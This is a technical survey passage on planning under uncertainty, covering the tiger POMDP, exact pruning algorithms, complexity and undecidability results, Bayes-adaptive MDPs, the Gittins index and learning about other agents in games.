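$$-1-1+0.745\times 6.68+0.255\times(-1)=2.72$$

The agent expected −1 with one decision left and −2 with two, so three is the shortest horizon on which it can expect a positive total reward. With three decisions left, too, every optimal plan can begin by listening. With four left, an agent that is more than about 93% sure of the tiger's side should open a door at once, because it can then expect to earn another 2.72 from its three remaining decisions.

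### Counting and pruning the lines

Exact planning takes a lot of computation because the number of lines can grow quickly at each step. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so without pruning, a list of $n$ lines produces $3n^2$ candidates at the next step. Most of these are useless, because for every belief some other plan is at least as good. Removing them at each step keeps the next list short.

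| Decisions left | Candidates if nothing is ever removed | Candidates if earlier lists are pruned | Lines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

Pruning is safe because long plans are built from shorter ones, one for each possible observation. If one of these shorter plans is useless, the planner can replace it with another that does at least as well at the belief the agent then holds.

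Some lines are easy to remove because a single other line is higher at every belief. One of the 27 two-step plans is to listen once and open the door opposite the sound. This plan opens the safe door only 85% of the time and is worth −7.5 at every belief, while listening twice is worth −2. Other lines are below the highest of several lines at every belief, but no single line is above them everywhere. If the reward for listening were −50, its line would be above the line for opening the left-hand door when the tiger was probably on the left, and above the line for the right-hand door when it was probably on the right. But the better of the two doors is always worth at least −45, so the agent would never have a reason to listen on its last decision.

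A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, settles both cases. To test a line $\alpha$, the program looks for the belief $b$ at which $\alpha$ beats its closest rival by the largest margin $\delta$:

$$\text{maximise }\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)\;\ge\;\delta+\sum_s b(s)\alpha'(s)\;\text{ for every other line }\alpha'$$

The probabilities $b(s)$ must also be non-negative and add up to one. If the largest margin is positive, we keep the line, because it is higher than every other line at the belief the program found. Otherwise we remove it. For the listening line in the one-step tiger problem, the program finds $b=0.5$ and a margin of 44. If the reward for listening were −50, the largest margin would be −5 and we would remove the line.

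### From enumeration to incremental pruning

Monahan's 1982 survey describes the simplest exact algorithm, which builds every candidate plan and then prunes. Sondik designed his one-pass algorithm to avoid building them all. It found the best plan at one belief, worked out the region of beliefs where that plan stayed best, and then searched across the region's borders for the next plan. *A corrected and improved computational scheme* (1991) fixed errors in the published version. Kaelbling and colleagues report that, at least on problems with few states, the method seems to run more slowly than enumeration.

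The witness algorithm, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced in the 1990s, builds the list one plan at a time. For each first action, it starts with a single plan that is best at some belief. It then takes a plan on the list, changes what that plan does after one observation, and uses a linear program to check whether the altered plan beats every plan on the list at some belief. If so, that belief is a "witness" that the list is incomplete, and the algorithm adds the best plan for that belief. It repeats this until no single change gives an improvement.

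Kaelbling and colleagues prove that this search cannot stop too early, even if the list lacks a plan that differs from all the others in several places at once. Suppose a missing plan is better at belief $b$ than the best plan on the list. Both plans start with the same action, so the difference between their values at $b$ is a sum with one term for each observation. At least one term must favour the missing plan. Copying the missing plan's part for that observation into the listed plan improves it at $b$, so a single change is enough to show that the list is incomplete.

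For each first action, the witness algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the lengths of the old and new lists. Earlier algorithms could take exponentially longer even when the new list was short. Its weakness is that the lists for separate actions can be much longer than the final list that combines them, although this seems to be rare in practice.

In 1996 Zhang and Liu proposed a simpler method, incremental pruning. Enumeration combines the choices for all the observations and then prunes, while incremental pruning combines the choices for the first two observations, prunes, adds the third, prunes again, and so on. With 100 lines and five observations, enumeration would build 10 billion sums for each action. If pruning always cuts the list to 200, incremental pruning would build 10,000 sums and then three batches of 20,000, for a total of 70,000.

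*Incremental Pruning* (Cassandra, Littman and Zhang, 2013), a 1997 conference paper that went online in 2013, explains why no intermediate list is longer than the final one. When a program combines two pruned lists and prunes the result, the new list is at least as long as either of the old ones, so the list never shrinks as the program adds observations.

### Plans that run without a belief

Kaelbling and colleagues brought this work together in 1998 to introduce artificial intelligence researchers to methods from operations research. Many planning programs of the time assumed that the agent would always know the state. Some allowed a fact to be true, false or unknown, but this left out degrees of confidence. An agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock may want to try it before looking it up. To weigh that choice, a planner needs probabilities, which a POMDP includes.

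The 1998 paper also shows that an agent can sometimes follow an optimal plan without calculating probabilities as it acts. The agent uses its starting belief to pick a line, then follows that line's conditional plan, which lists what to do after every observation. For problems with no fixed end, the plan can become a small graph with loops, where each node holds an action and each observation leads to the next node.

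In the tiger problem with discounted rewards, the regions of belief settle into a fixed pattern once the horizon reaches 56 steps. Linking the regions of one step to those of the next gives a graph that the agent can follow by remembering only its current node. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, which raises its belief that the tiger is on that side to about 0.96, whereas a lead of four would raise it to only 0.92. With a milder penalty for meeting the tiger, Cassandra and colleagues found plans in which the agent listens once, and then plans in which it does not listen at all.

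Over an infinite horizon the value function is still convex, but it may need infinitely many lines. For some problems with only two states, no finite graph is optimal, because the agent has to keep a count that can grow without limit.

### What computers could solve by 1998

In 1982 Monahan reported that one earlier algorithm had needed 110 seconds for a problem with two states and two actions, and warned that the number of linear pieces could quickly exceed the storage of any existing computer. In *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (1991), Lovejoy still found exact methods suitable only for the smallest models.

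Cassandra, Littman and Zhang ran the newer algorithms on nine test problems with 4 to 16 states, on a workstation of the time, and stopped any run that reached eight hours. The table gives times in seconds for five of the nine problems. The incremental pruning column gives times for a refined version that uses smaller linear programs.

| Problem | States | Actions | Observations | Steps | Final lines | Enumeration | Witness | Incremental pruning |
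|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part painting | 4 | 4 | 2 | 371 | 9 | 1,117 | 5,608 | 5,226 |
| 4×4 grid | 16 | 4 | 2 | 374 | 20 | 217 | 3,226 | 909 |
| Network | 7 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 438 | over 28,800 | 6,423 | 723 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 481 | over 28,800 | 1,677 | 146 |
| Aircraft identification | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 258 | over 28,800 | 417 | 166 |

Enumeration finished only three of the nine problems, but it was the fastest method on those three. All three had two observations and needed at most 20 lines in the end. With two observations, each action requires only one combination, so incremental pruning has no intermediate lists to shorten. On the network problem with 20 steps instead of 14, incremental pruning took 43 minutes, while the witness algorithm did not finish in eight hours.

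The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty in these results. The 4×4 grid has the most states of the five problems, yet its value function needed only 20 lines after 374 steps. The shuttle problem has half as many states but needed 481 lines after seven steps. Cassandra and colleagues had solved a problem with 23 states and 11 observations in under half an hour in 1994 because its optimal plan was a graph with only four nodes. Kaelbling and colleagues judged the witness algorithm generally impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

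Cassandra, Littman and Zhang found that the linear programs took more than 95% of the running time, so speeding them up was the obvious next step. *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Lee, 2013), a 1998 paper later posted online, reduced both the number and the size of the programs. It used the fact that two lines that never meet on the envelope don't need to be compared, so each program only has to consider a line's neighbours.

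Zhang and Lee tested this on the tiger problem and stopped after 20 steps, because rounding errors then made the old and new programs produce lists of different lengths. The linear programs took much less time, but finding the neighbours took most of the time saved. Zhang and Lee expected the saving to be larger with more actions and observations, because the program finds the neighbours only once per step.

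Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues thought exact algorithms were unlikely to solve large POMDPs by themselves, and complexity theorists had already proved that the worst cases are hard for any algorithm. By then, Kaelbling's group was getting very good plans for a robot in a hallway with 89 states and 16 observations by approximating the value function and concentrating on beliefs that came up often in simulation.

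## 1987 to 2001: proofs that exact planning is hard

The exact algorithms all ran slowly on some problems, however well they pruned. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gave a strong reason to doubt that better algorithms would fix this. It proved that an algorithm able to solve every POMDP quickly could also be used to quickly solve a wide range of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

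### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. The standard example is 3SAT, which gives a list of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$" and asks whether some choice of true and false makes them all true. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

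Each class includes the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class. Most theorists think the three classes differ, but nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE.

Planning becomes a yes-or-no question if we ask whether any plan has an expected total reward of at least $B$. For MDPs this question is in P, because backward induction is fast. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the same question is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs whose horizon is no longer than the number of states. The limit on the horizon matters because a number like 1,000,000 takes only a few digits to write but allows a very long plan. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, know of no exact classification for horizons written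 as ordinary numbers.

Planning is in PSPACE because a program can work through the possible futures one at a time. In the tiger problem, three actions and two observations give $6^{20}$ sequences over 20 decisions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Storing them all would be impractical, but the program only has to store the current sequence and a few running totals for each of the 20 steps.

### Turning a formula into a planning problem

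To prove that planning is PSPACE-hard, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis started from quantified formulas, such as

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\;\;(x\lor y)\land(y\lor z)\land(\lnot y\lor\lnot z)$$

This means that there is a value of $x$ such that, for every value of $y$, some value of $z$ makes all three clauses true. The formula is true because we can make $x$ true and $z$ the opposite of $y$. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

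The corresponding POMDP goes as follows:

1. Chance draws one of the three clauses, each with probability 1/3, and the agent does not see which.
2. The agent chooses the value of $x$.
3. Chance sets $y$ by a fair coin toss, and the agent sees the result.
4. The agent chooses the value of $z$.
5. The agent receives −1 if the drawn clause is false and 0 if it is true.

| Plan | When the agent loses | Expected reward |
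|---|---|---|
| $x$ true, $z$ the opposite of $y$ | Never | 0 |
| $x$ true, $z$ always true | Third clause drawn and $y$ true | −1/6 |
| $x$ false, $z$ the opposite of $y$ | First clause drawn and $y$ false | −1/6 |

No reward is positive, so an agent can average 0 only if it never loses. Every clause and every result of the coin tosses has some chance of coming up, so a plan that never loses must make all the clauses true however the coins land. Such a plan exists exactly when the formula is true. If we move $\forall y$ to the end, the formula becomes false. The agent then has to choose $z$ before it sees $y$, and its best expected reward is −1/6.

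The proof depends on hiding the clause from the agent, which forces the agent to satisfy all the clauses at once. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to make that one true, and could win even with the contradictory formula "$x$, and not $x$".

The POMDP is also small. Its state records the drawn clause, how many variables have values, whether the clause is true yet, and the latest coin toss. A formula with 100 clauses and 50 variables needs about 20,000 states, although there are $2^{50}$ ways to set the variables. Converting a formula to a POMDP is fast, so a fast planner would let us decide any quantified formula quickly.

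### Optimal plans that are too long to write down

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that slow planning probably can't always be done once in advance and stored as a small program. For some POMDPs, no small, fast program would choose the optimal action at every step, even if a robot's manufacturer had unlimited time to prepare it.

To see why, suppose that such a program always existed. Then a quantified formula would be true exactly when some small program wins for every clause and every sequence of coin tosses. A computer can quickly check whether a program wins for one clause and one sequence. $\Sigma_2^P$ is the class of problems that ask whether some short $X$ passes a quick test with every short $Y$, so every problem in PSPACE would belong to $\Sigma_2^P$. Theorists doubt this, because a quantified formula can switch between "there is" and "for every" at each new variable, while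 $\Sigma_2^P$ allows only one switch. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extended the result to approximately optimal policies, under a stronger assumption.

The obstacle is that the rule for choosing an action for each belief has no short description. The belief itself is easy to handle, because an agent can update it quickly and store it as one number per state. In the formula problem, the belief amounts to a list of the clauses that are not yet true.

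If the agent receives no observations, the optimal plan is a list of actions, one for each step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is NP-complete, so the plan may be hard to find, but it is short. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, gave complexity results for some cases between no observation and full observation.

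| What the agent sees at each step | Finite-horizon planning |
|---|---|
| The state | In P |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| The state with some probability, otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| The state with some probability, otherwise possibly a partial clue | PSPACE-complete |

In the third row, the agent only needs to know the last state it saw, when it saw it and the current time. These facts have few enough combinations for a plan to list an action for each. In the fourth row, the agent also gets clues between sightings, so it must again consider long histories. Bovy and colleagues proved that this case is hard by letting the agent see the true state half the time in a problem like the one above. There is still some chance that the agent never sees it, so a plan that never loses must work even then.

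Limiting the size of the plan makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best plan among those with short descriptions is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating the expected reward of a given short plan is hard, since it may involve exponentially many histories.

### Settling for a good plan

The 1987 proof concerns perfect plans, but an imperfect plan may be only slightly worse. If a formula has 3 clauses and 30 coin tosses, a plan might fail for only one clause and one sequence of tosses, giving an expected loss of about one three-billionth. Golowich and colleagues note that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proof rules out only approximations with exponentially small errors. It therefore doesn't show that planning to within an error of 0.01 is hard.

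Later proofs closed this gap. One appears in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), a 2001 paper that went online ten years later. Its proof uses a consequence of Adi Shamir's 1992 work on interactive proofs, which is that a computer can convert any PSPACE question into a formula with random coin tosses that the best plan satisfies either almost always or almost never.

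Their POMDP tests the whole formula instead of one random clause. First, the agent and coin flips set the variables. Then the agent has to repeat the values clause by clause. The process cannot store all the values, because it would need a separate state for every combination, so an agent could cheat by giving whichever value suits the current clause. To catch this, the process stores the value of one random variable without revealing which one. If the agent contradicts that value, it gets no further rewards. The process repeats the test $r$ times, so an agent caught early loses the rewards from all the remaining rounds.

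With 10 variables, 10,000 rounds and a failure rate below one in 1,024, the best plan earns more than 9,990 if the answer to the original question is yes, and at most 30 if it is no. An algorithm that always found a plan worth at least 1% of the optimum could tell these cases apart. So unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best expected reward. The result also holds for fixed additive errors. If we scale the rewards so that the total cannot exceed 1, the two values become about 0.5 and 0.0015, and an estimate within 0.2 of the true value would distinguish them.

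Planning remains hard when the agent acts only on its latest observation. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan used an example of two identical-looking states to show that such memoryless policies can earn much less reward, and Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard. Lusena and colleagues sketch the proof, which turns a 3SAT formula into a planning problem. At each step the agent sees the name of a variable and answers true or false. If the answer makes the current clause true, the process moves to the next clause. If not, it moves to the next variable in the same clause. The agent earns 1 for getting through every clause and 0 if it runs out of variables in any of them.

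A memoryless agent must give the same answer whenever it sees the same variable, so its policy assigns one value to each variable and earns 1 only if that assignment satisfies the formula. An agent with memory could change its answers from clause to clause and always earn 1. In this problem, the best memoryless policy is therefore harder to find than the best policy with memory. Lusena and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one.

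### When the problem has no fixed end

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that without a limit on the horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They built on a known result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that move at random among a finite set of states as they read a string of symbols. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, describes these automata as POMDPs without observations, in which the string is the plan. Fijalkow's short proof shows how a belief over a handful of states can store an unlimited amount of information.

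The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which gives a list of pairs of strings, such as:

| Pair | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the top strings joined in order match the bottom strings joined in order. Here the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works and gives 101110011 on both sides. No algorithm can decide for every list whether such a sequence exists.

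A machine can encode a whole string of binary digits in its probability of accepting. It reads the digits in order and tosses a fair coin at each one. On heads it stops, and accepts if that digit is 1. On tails it goes on to the next digit. It has a $1/2^i$ chance of stopping at the $i$-th digit, so its probability of accepting 101110011 is the binary fraction 0.101110011, about 0.725.

The agent's plan is a sequence of pairs. A hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the machine reads the top strings or the bottom ones, and on the bottom row it swaps accepting and rejecting. If the top and bottom strings have binary fractions $t$ and $b$, the plan succeeds with probability

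$$p = \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12(1-b)$$

The machine's acceptance probability $p$ is exactly 1/2 when the strings match. (A small adjustment deals with zeros at the end, since 0.1 and 0.10 are equal.) To turn this into a threshold question, Fijalkow runs two independent copies of the machine on the same plan and counts a success when the first accepts and the second rejects. That has probability $p(1-p)$, which reaches 1/4 only if $p=1/2$. So a program that could always tell whether some plan reaches 1/4 would solve Post's problem.

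The emptiness question can be undecidable even for an automaton with only seven states. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructed one for which this holds when only the starting distribution varies. In planning terms, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting belief, even though the states and rules are fixed.

A finite horizon avoids this problem because it leaves only finitely many plans to check. With a limit of four pairs, the list above allows 120 sequences, and a program can calculate the exact success probability of each. With no limit, a program can keep trying longer sequences, but if none works, the search never ends.

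Discounting helps only with approximation. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that the threshold question stays undecidable with discounted rewards, while the undecidability results for approximation apply to undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 149 steps adds less than 0.01, so a finite-horizon planner can get that close to the optimum. Lengthening the horizon also settles the threshold question, unless the optimum equals the threshold exactly, in which case the planner never stops. Without discounting, even approximating the optimum may be undecidable. Fijalkow's proof shows that no algorithm can always distinguish automata for which some strings succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 from those for which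 no string does better than 1/2.

### Two curses

People who build practical planners describe the same difficulty as two "curses", both discussed in Pineau, Gordon and Thrun's *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011). The curse of dimensionality is that each added state adds a dimension to the space of beliefs, because a belief assigns a probability to every state. The curse of history is that the number of plans that depend on past observations grows exponentially with the horizon.

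Each curse affects a different method. A planner can round beliefs to a grid, whose size grows quickly with the number of states but need not grow with the horizon. Alternatively, it can follow a tree of possible futures from the starting belief, which grows with the horizon but need not grow with the number of states. The table assumes that the grid's probabilities are multiples of 0.01 and that the tree has three actions and two observations.

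| Number of states, or steps | Beliefs on the grid | Histories in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 36 |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 7,776 |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion | 60 million |

Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, note that existing bounds for algorithms that sample beliefs address either the curse of dimensionality (many states) or the curse of history (many steps). A grid over beliefs works for a problem with two states and a thousand steps, and a search tree works for one with a thousand states and three steps. Neither works for the formula problems, because longer formulas need both more states and more steps.

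### What the proofs assume

The proofs that planning is hard for a complexity class are complete, but except for the infinite-horizon result, no one has proved that the classes differ.

| Conclusion | False if |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves every finite-horizon POMDP | P = PSPACE |
| Some optimal policies have no small, fast program | PSPACE = $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| No polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a fixed fraction of the optimum | P = PSPACE |
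| No polynomial-time algorithm always finds the best memoryless policy | P = NP |
| No algorithm decides every infinite-horizon threshold question | Never: the proof needs no such assumption |

The first and third conclusions are safer than the fourth because they assume only that P ≠ PSPACE, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. For teams whose members see different things, planning is hard for NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is proven to differ from P.

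All these results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every POMDP, but they don't show how long a typical one takes to solve. Lusena and colleagues point out that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many problems. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, make a similar point about NP-hard problems, which are often manageable in practice because real problems have more structure. The formula problems are unusual because the agent gets no information about which clause was drawn at random, while a robot's sensors usually give it some information about where it is.

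## The 1990s and early 2000s: unknown rules and unknown peers enter the state

The algorithms and hardness proofs so far concern an agent that knows the rules of its environment but cannot see the state. Many agents can see the state but don't know the rules. In an example from *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), an online shop can see what is in a customer's basket but does not know how likely the customer is to buy the next product it suggests. J. J. Martin worked out a Bayesian treatment of unknown transition probabilities in a 1967 book, building on Bellman and Kalaba's adaptive processes. Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), gave the model its modern form, the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

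### Counts of past transitions join the state

An agent that sees the state $s$ but does not know $T$ can keep a table $n$ with one count, $n(s,a,s')$, for each possible transition. Each count is the number of times the agent has seen that transition plus a starting number that expresses its prior. If every starting number is 1, the agent initially treats all possible values of $T$ as equally likely. It estimates the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$ as $n(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$, where $N(s,a)$ is the total of the counts for that state and action. The same rule, with only two outcomes, applied to the partner who may refuse.

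The pair $(s,n)$ is called a hyperstate. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and reaches $s'$, one count goes up by one. Write $n^+$ for the new table. With $V_0=0$, the Bellman equation is

$$V_k(s,n)=\max_a\Big(R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\frac{n(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}\,V_{k-1}(s',n^+)\Big)$$

As with the partner, the unknown $T$ is a hidden state that never changes, so the earlier proof that beliefs are sufficient still holds. The equation assumes that the agent knows the rewards and that learning about one action in one state gives no evidence about any other state-action pair.

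The machine from the first section earns 10 a day when sound and 2 when worn, wears out with probability 0.2 and costs 3 to repair. Suppose it also has a high speed, at which it earns 13 when sound but wears out with an unknown probability $q$. The owner can see the machine's condition and starts with a count of 1 for "stays sound" and 1 for "wears out", so the first estimate of $q$ is 1/2.

| Days left | Condition | Estimate of $q$ | Normal speed | High speed | Repair |
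|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Any | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| 2 | Worn | Any | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | Sound | 1/3 | 20.8 | 22.33 | 10 |
| 2 | Sound | 1/2 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 10 |
| 3 | Sound | 1/2 | 28.64 | 29.17 | 17.8 |

When the estimate of $q$ is 1/2, normal speed is better with two days left, but high speed is better with three. If the machine survives a day at high speed, the estimate falls to 1/3, and high speed is then worth using again. The value of high speed with three days left is $13+\tfrac12\times 22.33+\tfrac12\times 10$.

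A planner that kept the estimate at 1/2 would replace 22.33 with 20.8, value high speed at 28.40 and choose normal speed. *EUBRL* (2025) calls the problem such a planner solves the "mean MDP". Many learning programs solve it repeatedly, updating the belief between plans, because full Bayesian planning takes too much computation.

### Why this solves exploration in principle

Reinforcement learning researchers describe a trade-off between exploration, trying actions to learn about them, and exploitation, taking the action that currently looks best. Duff and Barto point out in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that the Bayesian approach had already resolved this trade-off in principle in Bellman and Kalaba's 1959 work. The owner of the machine never has to choose between exploring and exploiting because the expected total for each action already includes the value of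 what the owner would learn, as with the partner.

A plan that solves the equation is called Bayes-optimal. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) describes such plans as the gold standard for exploration, since no other plan has a higher expected reward under the agent's prior. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes that an agent following one still earns less on average than an agent that knows the rules could. An owner who knew $q$ would average 30.91 over three days, compared with 29.17 for the Bayes-optimal owner.

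The guarantee is only as good as the prior. An owner who starts with counts of 1 for "stays sound" and 9 for "wears out" will use normal speed with three days left, even if high speed causes no wear. Planning cannot correct this, because the owner expects a test of high speed to fail and cost too much.

### How the states multiply

Duff and Barto use a small problem with two states and two actions to show how quickly planning over hyperstates grows. The problem has four unknown probabilities with two counts each, so a hyperstate consists of the visible state and eight counts. Each step has two possible actions with two outcomes each, so the number of histories quadruples. There are fewer hyperstates than histories, because histories that contain the same transitions in a different order lead to the same counts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the number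 of hyperstates as $4^{\text{depth}}$, which is therefore too high.

| Steps taken | Histories | Distinct hyperstates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 46 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,625 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 128,094 |

For a fixed set of states and actions, the number of hyperstates eventually grows as a power of the horizon. The exponent is 6 in this problem, so a computer could plan exactly for 20 steps. With ten states and four actions, the exponent is 390. Exact planning is then infeasible, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still samples possible futures instead, an approach the next section covers.

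Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, asked when the problem is easier. They assume the agent has a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one. The information horizon is the number of steps after which the agent is guaranteed to know which environment it is in, whatever it does. From then on it can follow the ordinary optimal plan for that environment. With ten visible states, 1,000 possible beliefs, a horizon of 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 10, their algorithm needs about 90 times less computation than plain backward induction.

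The condition is strict. The machine's owner could run it at normal speed forever and learn nothing about $q$, so the information horizon in that problem is infinite. Arumugam and Singh also acknowledge that a designer will rarely know the horizon in advance.

The second idea is to merge beliefs that are close together. If every belief is within a distance $\delta$ of one the planner keeps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss from the first step of an $H$-step problem is at most $4\delta(H-1)H^2$. For ten steps this is $3600\,\delta$, so a planner with two possible environments would need about 18,000 beliefs to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. The number rises steeply with each further environment. The bound covers the worst case, so a much coarser set of beliefs may work well in practice.

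### The Gittins index

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the belief splits into parts that the planner can handle separately. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown payoffs, and choosing one option neither changes the others nor gives evidence about them. There is no visible state, so a hyperstate is only a set of beliefs, one for each option. With ten options and 100 possible beliefs about each, there are $10^{20}$ combinations.

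In the 1970s John Gittins showed that the planner does not need to consider the combinations if the problem has no fixed end and discounts each later reward by a constant factor $\gamma$. The planner can give each option a number that depends only on the belief about that option, and the optimal plan always takes the option with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the best average reward that the option can offer when the agent may stop using it at any time:

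$$\nu=\max_{\tau}\frac{E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t\big]}$$

where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop. Ten options with 100 beliefs each need only 1,000 index values.

For example, suppose an option pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.9$. The agent should try it once and drop it if it pays 0. The expected discounted reward is $0.5\times 10=5$ and the expected discounted time is $1+0.5\times 9=5.5$, so the index is $5/5.5\approx 0.909$. The agent should therefore try this option rather than take a sure 0.9 each time, even though the option's expected payoff per try is only 0.5.

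The decomposition fails when the options are linked. In the machine problem, running at high speed can wear the machine, which changes the value of running at normal speed. The decomposition can also fail when the horizon is fixed, because the value of learning about one option then depends on how many decisions will go to the others.

Duff and Barto tried to extend the index to problems with visible states. Each time the agent reaches a state, their method treats each action as an option whose payoff is everything the agent will collect before it returns to that state, then takes the action with the highest index. This accounts for some of the value of information, but it assumes that the agent will follow the mean-MDP plan until it returns. Duff and Barto reported no experiments with the method.

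### Fictitious play

Other agents can be as hard to predict as an unfamiliar environment. The earliest simple method for learning about them is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts how often the other has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the other's next action, and plays the best reply. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other.

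The counts in fictitious play are the same as the counts in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The difference is that fictitious play looks only at the next round. This matters in the "penalty game", which Claus and Boutilier designed to cause trouble for learning programs. Two agents each choose option 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
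| **0** | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| **1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | −20 | 0 | 10 |

If both agents start with a count of 1 for each option, they expect an average reward of −3.33 from option 0 or 2 and 0.67 from option 1. Each chooses option 1, sees the other do the same, and keeps choosing it forever, so they receive 2 a round when they could receive 10.

### The peer's strategy as part of the state

In the 1990s David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch built agents that planned against a model of their opponent. They represented the opponent's strategy as a small machine whose internal state changes in response to its input. In later work their agent kept a belief over several such machines and valued each action for both its reward and what it would reveal about the opponent. They also stressed that testing an opponent can be dangerous.

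The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game they used for their experiments, shows why. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or plays "grim", which means cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever. The two types behave identically until the agent defects.

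Let $b$ be the probability that the opponent always cooperates. Over ten rounds, an agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns $9\times 3+5=32$. An agent that defects from the start expects $5+9(1+4b)$, which exceeds 32 only if $b$ is above 1/2. At $b=0.1$ it expects 17.6. By defecting once, the agent learns exactly which type it faces, but it may also provoke nine rounds of punishment. An agent using fictitious play would defect immediately whatever its counts, because defecting earns more in any single round.

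Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined unknown rules and unknown peers in one model. Their belief state $b$ has four parts: a distribution over the possible rules and rewards, a distribution over the other agents' strategies, the visible state, and whatever part of the history those strategies depend on. If $a'$ stands for the other agents' actions and $b'$ for the updated belief state, then

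$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_{a'}P(a'\mid b)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a,a',b)\sum_r P(r\mid a,a',b)\,\big(r+\gamma V(b')\big)$$

An action now has value for what it reveals about the environment and the other agents, and for how it changes what those agents do next.

### What the experiments found

Solving this equation exactly is infeasible for most games, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. One, which they call BOL, works out the belief after each possible result of the next action and values that belief as if the agent would learn nothing more. The other, BVPI, samples five possible models of the game, solves each one, and scores each action by its average value plus a bonus for what the agent might learn. The bonus counts only knowledge that would change the agent's choice. If the best action seems to be worth 8 and the second best 6, the agent gains nothing by learning that the second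 is worth 7, but gains 1 by learning that it is worth 9.

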